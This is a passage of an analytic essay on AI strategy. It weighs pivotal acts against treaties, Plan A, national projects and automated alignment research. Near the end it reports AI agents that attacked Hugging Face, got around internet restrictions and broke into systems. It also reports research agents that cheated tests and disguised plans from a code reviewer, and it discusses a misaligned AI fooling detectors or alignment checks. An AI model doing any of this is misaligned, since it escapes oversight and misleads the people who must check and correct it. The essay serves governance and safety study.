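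Some biases discourage action. Employees may fear prison, executives may prefer to keep selling a profitable product, and most people are reluctant to destroy other people's property. Bostrom and colleagues accept that where such inhibitions are already too strong, discouraging people further would make things worse. But these inhibitions affect some people more than others, and a team that overcame them all would probably be unusually confident in its AI.

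### Alexander's norm for well-meaning teams

Alexander proposed making it a norm for well-meaning teams to carry out a pivotal act if they happen to become able to. He didn't think this would speed up a race. He argued that people who want to seize power will do so regardless of the norm, so a norm against pivotal acts would restrain only people who care about others. He also thought good people should be equally happy for any other good person to succeed, and so would have no need to race each other.

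His argument works best if holding back would almost certainly let someone careless destroy the world. The act would then have a high true value, and the curse would matter little because most teams would be right to act.

If the value of acting is uncertain or slightly negative, the norm creates almost exactly the situation in which the unilateralist's curse arises, because under it several altruistic teams are each supposed to act on their own judgement. Each team also has to decide whether it is itself good, and hardly any team will decide that it isn't.

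Good people might race each other too, because they can share the same values and still disagree about the factual question of whose AI is safe. If each of two teams thinks its own AI is 70% likely to be aligned and the other's only 40%, each will want to build its AI first for everyone's sake. Alexander acknowledged that "good" and "bad" were simplistic terms but doubted that more moral detail would change much.

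One supporter wanted AGI developers to take pivotal acts more seriously than Alexander did, and to start earlier. The supporter argued that refusing to consider such acts means giving up on every future in which the first AGIs are very powerful. The supporter compared them to nuclear deterrence, a strange strategy that people adopted because nuclear weapons were a strange technology. The supporter also hoped the major players would discuss the options together before anyone had to choose.

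That discussion would address the curse better than the norm does. Under a safer version of the norm, a team would act only if its estimate was high enough to allow for other teams' judgements and its own bias, and if informed outsiders agreed. A team following this version would sometimes miss its chance to act.

### Waiting until agreement has failed

A stricter rule would make a pivotal act the last resort. One critic thought it unwise to make a good future depend on a worldwide coup carried out with AI. The critic wanted people to try hard for an agreement, and to consider less consensual options if and only if that failed.

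A researcher who had earlier favoured some pivotal acts, but had come to prefer international agreements, asked how anyone would know that agreement had failed. By the time people were sure, it would probably be too late to prepare anything else. The researcher wasn't defending a plan to act, but thought that anyone who saw a pivotal act as humanity's last hope would need to know when they could start working on it.

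The objection is strong because negotiations rarely fail on a definite date. Governments can leave the talks and return, an election can bring in a more cooperative leader, and somebody can nearly always suggest another round. If preparing an AI for the act takes two years and a rival is three years away, the team has to start within a year, when a treaty may still look possible.

One answer is to prepare a pivotal act while negotiations continue and carry it out only if they fail. But the preparations could wreck the negotiations if other governments discovered them, and people with a fallback plan may compromise less.

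The teams could instead agree on a test in advance. They might treat the talks as failed if a major government was still refusing inspections by a certain date, or if somebody started training an AI above a certain size without permission. Any such test would sometimes be wrong. With a strict test, the teams would have less time to act, and with a loose one, they might start a pivotal act while a treaty was still possible.

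The unilateralist's curse also applies to the judgement that talks have failed. If each of five teams has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding this, and their errors are independent, there is again a 58% chance that at least one does. The last-resort rule would therefore work better if somebody other than the teams decided when talks had failed. If governments couldn't agree on who should decide, the teams would still have to judge for themselves.

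### Yudkowsky's case against desperate measures

In April 2022, two months before his list of reasons to expect doom, Yudkowsky argued against most gambles, even though he thinks humanity is very likely to die without one. He suggested that since survival looked unattainable, people should try to help humanity "die with dignity", by which he meant improving its odds of survival, however slightly. He published the essay on April Fools' Day, but the argument was serious.

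He warned against reasoning that a scheme must be worth trying because everyone will die if it doesn't work. People who make one comfortable assumption for this reason tend to make another at the next problem, and soon they are planning for a world very unlike the real one. Their schemes also use up resources and often do harm. He thought humanity's best chance was for people to keep facing the facts, so that they could make use of unexpected good luck.

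He also thought that plans in this field work far less often than they appear to. If a scheme seems to have a 40% chance, he wrote, its real chance is zero, and even one that looked certain to him might work half the time. This changes the earlier calculation, in which a pessimist should accept any attempt with more than a 2% chance of success. An attempt that looked 26% likely to work would pass that test at face value, but by Yudkowsky's rule its real chance is zero, so it would not pass.

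*Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objects that Yudkowsky's framing is depressing and would make some people less effective. In card games, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still save them. Planning around those cards is sensible, but a player may start to believe the next card will be one of them, which is the habit Yudkowsky warned against.

His opposition to breaking moral rules in a crisis goes back to 2008. *Ethical Injunctions* argues that people should keep some rules even when breaking them seems right. Someone who concludes that they should rob a bank for the greater good is more likely to have reasoned badly than to have found a real exception. Some kinds of action also have a history of going badly wrong in ways nobody had considered. He rejected the reply that a clever person could account for these dangers and then decide, because the same faulty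 mind would be doing the new calculation. He noticed that people who thought they had outgrown their ethics always wanted the rules loosened.

Much of his case for pivotal acts is consistent with this. His list describes what would have to happen for humanity to survive, and he didn't think anybody was on course to do it safely. Some of the acts he had in mind, such as uploading researchers, needn't involve attacking anyone. When he said he would accept an AI with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people, he presumably meant the real chance, not a hopeful team's estimate. By his rule for discounting plans, an AI would have to look almost certain to work before he gave it even odds.

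A forcible shutdown of every rival is harder to reconcile with the essays. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* includes the rule that, for the good of the tribe, nobody should cheat to seize power, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. A small team that secretly disabled everyone else's computers would come very close to breaking that rule. Yudkowsky thought a well-designed AI might not need such rules, because power wouldn't corrupt it as it tends to corrupt humans. But the rules would still apply to the people deciding whether their AI was well designed and whether to let it act.

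He left room for exceptions because he doubted he could endorse rules that hold in every situation. In the 2022 essay he described himself as relatively safe to be around, because he would do something extreme and unethical only if it would really save the world, and he knew that in practice it wouldn't. He worried that some of his admirers were less safe, and said he had failed to teach them whatever it was he knew.

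More recently, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he argues that only an international treaty can deal with the danger, and that illegal or violent action against a single company or data centre wouldn't change where AI is heading. This fits his earlier view that stopping one developer isn't enough, but his argument doesn't cover a team that could stop all of them.

His restraint depends heavily on his belief that desperate measures won't work. A team that thought it had an aligned AI would no longer share that belief, so it would lose much of this reason for restraint just when a mistake could kill everyone.

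## What are the alternatives, and what are their risks?

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), Critch separated the outcome a pivotal act aims for from the way people bring it about. He wanted humanity to reach that outcome without leaving the decision to one team. In a pivotal process, many states and companies would each contribute.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become much more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters would shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. One group might design the emitters, another might build them, and each country could install its own. Critch asked readers to assume that this would be enough to make humanity safe, because he wanted to discuss who should do the work.

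He thought a process would be safer because it could happen piece by piece instead of changing the whole world at once. He also thought it would be easier because it would avoid the fear and distrust he expected a unilateral plan to cause. He accepted Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists, but took it as a reason not to give one actor the whole job.

### Does a process hide the coercion?

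Yudkowsky thought Critch had only made the coercion harder to see. He asked sarcastically whether AI drones would keep civilian casualties down by killing political leaders who refused to have their countries' computers monitored, and who would control the drones. He also asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether it included protection against Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting a hardware weakness.

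One reader answered that Rowhammer works only if the attacker knows the exact hardware and software, can run code on the machine, and has enough uninterrupted time. Engineers can already build systems that are practically impossible to hack, for example by having three separate computers check each other. But the detector in an AI immune system couldn't be that simple. Another reader pointed out that it would have to process huge amounts of information from unsafe machines and accept software updates, so a superhuman hacker could probably get in. A rogue AI would then only need to stop the detector from raising the alarm until it had reached computers that the emitters couldn't disable.

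A reader also suspected that the emitters would in effect be missiles, since non-nuclear pulse weapons seem to rely on explosives. A false alarm would then mean firing a missile at someone's computers. If the suspected AI were in China or Russia, using an American emitter against it might start a war.

Yudkowsky is right that dividing up the work doesn't make it voluntary, but shared control does prevent some abuses. A country that controls only the emitters on its own territory can't disable everyone else's computers. Failure would also usually do less harm, because a pivotal act that stops halfway leaves angry rivals with working machines, whereas even a stalled shared process leaves the world with better computer security.

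The main danger of a process is that it takes too long. If it needs ten years and rivals have a constant combined hazard rate of 0.10 per year, there is a 63% chance that one of them builds powerful AI first. That chance is lower if the early stages of the process slow the rivals down.

### MIRI turns to governments

MIRI gradually gave up on its 2017 plan, which relied on an AGI to end the acute risk period. At the end of 2020, Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. Its main policy goal was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better.

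MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public had been more receptive than it expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that governments should stop large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum later that year, each guest was first asked for their probability of doom. MIRI still considered policy work very unlikely to save humanity, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. If governments wouldn't agree to a halt yet, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to impose a halt later.

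A halt doesn't solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares hope people would use the time to enhance human intelligence, perhaps by uploading, and then have those smarter people work on alignment. This resembles Yudkowsky's story of the fifty uploaded researchers, except that humans would have to invent the technology without a superhuman AI.

Readers of the announcement doubted that the plan could be carried out soon, since uploading seemed decades away. One reader also worried that even the nicest person, once uploaded and made superintelligent, might destroy humanity by accident. Another replied that people could upload many different minds and improve them slowly, so that none got far ahead of the rest.

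### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes what a halt would involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition, governed by an executive council that initially had only those two members, and would then bring in as many other countries as possible. The authors expect an American pause without China to gain about six months, and a pause by both countries without the rest of the world to gain perhaps two years.

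The agreement would limit the total number of operations that developers could use to train an AI. Nobody could train one with more than 10²⁴ operations, and training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 model took. People could keep using existing AIs.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to find the world's AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, electricity use, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would need roughly two to four years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

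The agreement would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues say is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, training that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 40 in five years and one in less than nine. A single invention can also bring a sudden jump in efficiency. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of seven. Scher and colleagues think a research ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work, and inspectors could interview them.

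If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the country's AI projects. So the treaty also allows coercion, but it sets out beforehand who may use it and for what. A government can also refuse to sign or ask for changes, which nobody could do with a secret pivotal act.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a less restrictive proposal written as a detailed story. *AI 2040* calls the proposal a recommendation, not a prediction, and "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040.

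Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace about 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can audit. Companies keep training better AIs, up to a ceiling that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as capable as the best human experts, and use billions of them to work on alignment. The AIs stay inside guarded buildings whose network connections are so slow that copying one out would take decades.

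The two plans differ in how much they allow.

| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| New training | Nothing above 10²⁴ operations | Allowed below a rising ceiling |
| Research on algorithms | Banned if it advances AI towards superintelligence | Published, so that others can check it |
| Computing power | Monitored | Monitored, and growing quickly |
| Length | As long as necessary, perhaps decades | Superintelligence in 2040, or later if alignment isn't ready |
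| If a country breaks the deal | Sanctions, then disruption of its projects | Destruction of the computers built since the deal |

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the authors think there is a 5 to 20% chance that something like Plan A will happen. Even if it does, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. He still considers every alternative worse.

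The plan also has to start early. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AIs will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, and Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. If both are right, that work would have to begin by the end of 2027 at the latest.

### Secret projects

The obvious way to cheat on the agreement is to run a secret project. Alexander reports an estimate that a country using the 1.5% of chips nobody had found would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret project would both stay hidden and move fast enough at less than 10%, and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. A reader replied that China might still gain from cheating, because the agreement would slow America down even if the secret project failed.

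In one branch of the story, a secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million. Running for a year at half speed, even that small share could perform several thousand times as many operations as MIRI's draft would allow for any training run. Plan A relies on the official projects staying ahead of such a project, whereas MIRI would rather stop while there are fewer chips to hide.

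If a secret project won, the result could be as bad as a pivotal act that misses one rival. The most powerful AI would belong to whoever had been most willing to break the agreement, and its developers would have worked in a hurry without outside review. But the other countries would have gained years of warning and safety research.

### What if the deal collapses?

Plan A could leave the world in more danger than if nobody had tried it. During the agreement, countries would build enormous numbers of chips without using them to race. If the agreement failed, they could turn all those chips to AI research at once. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this matters little to somebody who already expects a 99% chance of extinction, but a great deal to somebody who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a shortage of computing power would otherwise prevent an explosion in AI ability.

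Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the deal holds and 60% if it collapses. Someone who thinks the risk without a deal is 50% should support one that has more than an 18% chance of holding, while someone who thinks the risk without a deal is 10% should require more than a 91% chance.

The AI Futures Project proposes making the extra computers easy to destroy. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres, or the two could build them in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. An attack there would be less likely to start a world war. This is a limited version of burning all the GPUs that the owners have agreed to in advance. Destroying the computers would return the world to roughly the number of chips it had before the deal, but the algorithms that researchers had published in the meantime would remain.

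MIRI's draft would add less to what a country could use to break out, because it stops large training runs and bans the relevant research. But it leaves existing chips in place, and MIRI admits that a country might use them to break out quickly. If the world dismantled its chips and chip factories, a country might need ten years or more to rebuild, but MIRI thought it would be harder to get governments to agree to that.

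### How long can a halt last?

Scher and colleagues want the halt to continue until alignment researchers have a several-year record of solving the problems they set themselves. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Alexander wants the agreement to achieve its purpose within a decade or two, because agreements between rivals tend to collapse. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026.

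If an agreement has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 74% chance of lasting ten years but only a 40% chance of lasting thirty. At 5% a year, those chances fall to 60% and 21%. A longer halt would therefore give researchers more time but be less likely to last its full term.

Keeping a halt going for decades might require AI. If dangerous training gradually moved from huge data centres to ordinary computers, human inspectors couldn't watch every machine. Governments might then want AI to do the monitoring, which would bring back some of the dangers of a pivotal act. But this AI could be weaker than one that had to overcome the whole world. Yudkowsky's argument against weak pivotal acts assumes opponents who are trying not to be stopped, but most governments would have agreed to the monitoring. The remaining cheats would still be a problem, and a later government might want to turn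 the system against its own citizens.

Plan A ends with governments giving AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, once everybody is confident that the AIs are aligned. Humans would go on running ordinary policy. Alexander's reason for the handover is that the remaining threats would come from people. It would be a huge transfer of power and a critical try in Carlsmith's sense, but it would follow years of public research and have the governments' consent.

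Critics have called Plan A's chip controls a "global panopticon". In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander recalls a story about technologists who insist that only a world dictatorship could enforce what officials consider ordinary regulation. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse powers to track chips and researchers, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

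### How far had slowing down got by the end of 2026?

So far, companies have paused briefly and governments have started to talk. OpenAI stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced another, broader pause after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, and by late November the company was selling GPT-6.2 Astra.

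These pauses gained little time, because no company had promised to wait for the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic promised to bring in the evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

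Later in September the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on superintelligence, with another exchange due by November. MIRI's staged version of its treaty begins with this kind of confidence building, which is still a long way from letting foreign inspectors into data centres. But if the talks fail, the two countries will have lost little except time.

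### Can AI solve alignment first?

A developer could also use its AI to do alignment research and put off anything drastic until the research succeeds. Somebody would still have to stop any developer that ignored the results, but success could make a later pivotal act much less likely to fail.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested a small version of this for Anthropic in August 2026. They chose ten faults that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattery, power seeking and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to improve a small AI model. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, and tried it for about half an hour on one chip. They could see each other's results and build on them.

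The researchers made cheating difficult. The agents never saw the test questions, and had to describe each method before they learned its score. They also had to improve on several tests, because failing to improve on even one reduced the overall score to zero. The researchers then checked the best methods on a test the agents didn't know about, in open-ended conversations, and on larger models.

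The agents found methods that improved all ten faults, and the gains carried over to the hidden tests and to models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the best method closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic. The 28 human researchers had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had up to eight hours to propose an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the humans worked on, after 6.4 hours on average.

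That comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so a developer could afford to run many agents. Starting from a human idea made no difference to the agents' performance.

Another of their experiments is closer to what a developer would need, because it used a weaker AI to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours making training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. That is impressive, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit could only detect the kinds of faults its designers had thought of.

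### What if the helper is unaligned?

The most dangerous faults may again be ones that no test reveals. Chen and colleagues list this as one way their approach could fail, because the agents have nothing to improve if nobody can measure the fault. They also worry that some faults appear only during work that takes days. Alignment research would then be slower than capabilities research, where it's easier to see what works.

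The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. A few tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed their code. None of this affected the reported results, but these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and agents that did try could have been harder to catch.

When Anthropic investigated incidents in which its models had broken into real systems, it found that its pre-release audits had shown no sign of misalignment that severe. So even a company that tests its models carefully could choose a misaligned one to supervise alignment research.

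Suppose there is a 70% chance that the helper is aligned and produces a sound solution, and a 30% chance that it is misaligned and produces a convincing false one. If tests pass every sound solution and catch half of the false ones, a solution that passes has an 82% chance of being sound. If they catch nine in ten false ones, the chance is 96%. The plan therefore depends on how well people can check the work, and Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about that.

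Scher and colleagues doubt that an early AGI would be aligned or controllable enough to trust. They add that a more capable AI would be better at solving alignment but more dangerous to build. Kokotajlo is more hopeful if people have time. He thinks a billion aligned AIs that are as good as human researchers and think a hundred times faster could plausibly solve the problem in a few years, but he finds it absurd to think developers could do it in three months.

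If automated alignment research merely fails, the developers lose some time and can still stop. But if the AI doing the research is misaligned and fools them, they may give power to its successor, with much the same result as a pivotal act with a misaligned AI. Automated research is therefore safer than acting immediately only if the developers remain willing to conclude that it hasn't worked.

### A national project

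One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement expected an American president to take over the AI companies, and didn't expect governments to pursue treaties or wait. The reader thought a takeover would appeal to a president because many voters dislike the companies and the promise is easy to explain. Since the country had once banned alcohol outright, the reader saw no reason to assume it would avoid such a drastic step.

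A takeover could lead to the national project that MIRI considers in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, in which the American government races to build advanced AI first and then uses its lead to control AI development worldwide. This would be a pivotal act by a state, at least in the narrow sense. The government wouldn't have to fear arrest, and it could use spies, soldiers and diplomats to help stop rivals, so it might manage with a less powerful AI than a company would need. But it would still face the first critical try, and racing would leave it less time to prepare.

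Rivals would also know about a national project before it was finished. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) found that the country's AI supply chain was badly exposed to espionage and sabotage, partly because data centres rely on components made in China. If China stole the AI, America would have paid to create its most dangerous competitor. If China couldn't steal it, it would be tempted to sabotage the project, for the reasons Hendrycks and colleagues give. A failed national project could therefore start a war or speed up a race years before anyone attempted the pivotal act. If the project succeeded, a few officials might hold power that no election could take away.

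The best safeguard would be a project that could change course. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the project keep assessing how hard alignment is and stay able to abandon rapid development if it can't proceed safely. Staff would have to report dangerous abilities promptly, and would have formal ways to dissent and whistleblower protection. A government that found alignment too hard could then offer its rivals a halt while it was still ahead. It is doubtful that it would, because by then it would have spent years telling its citizens that losing the race would be a disaster.
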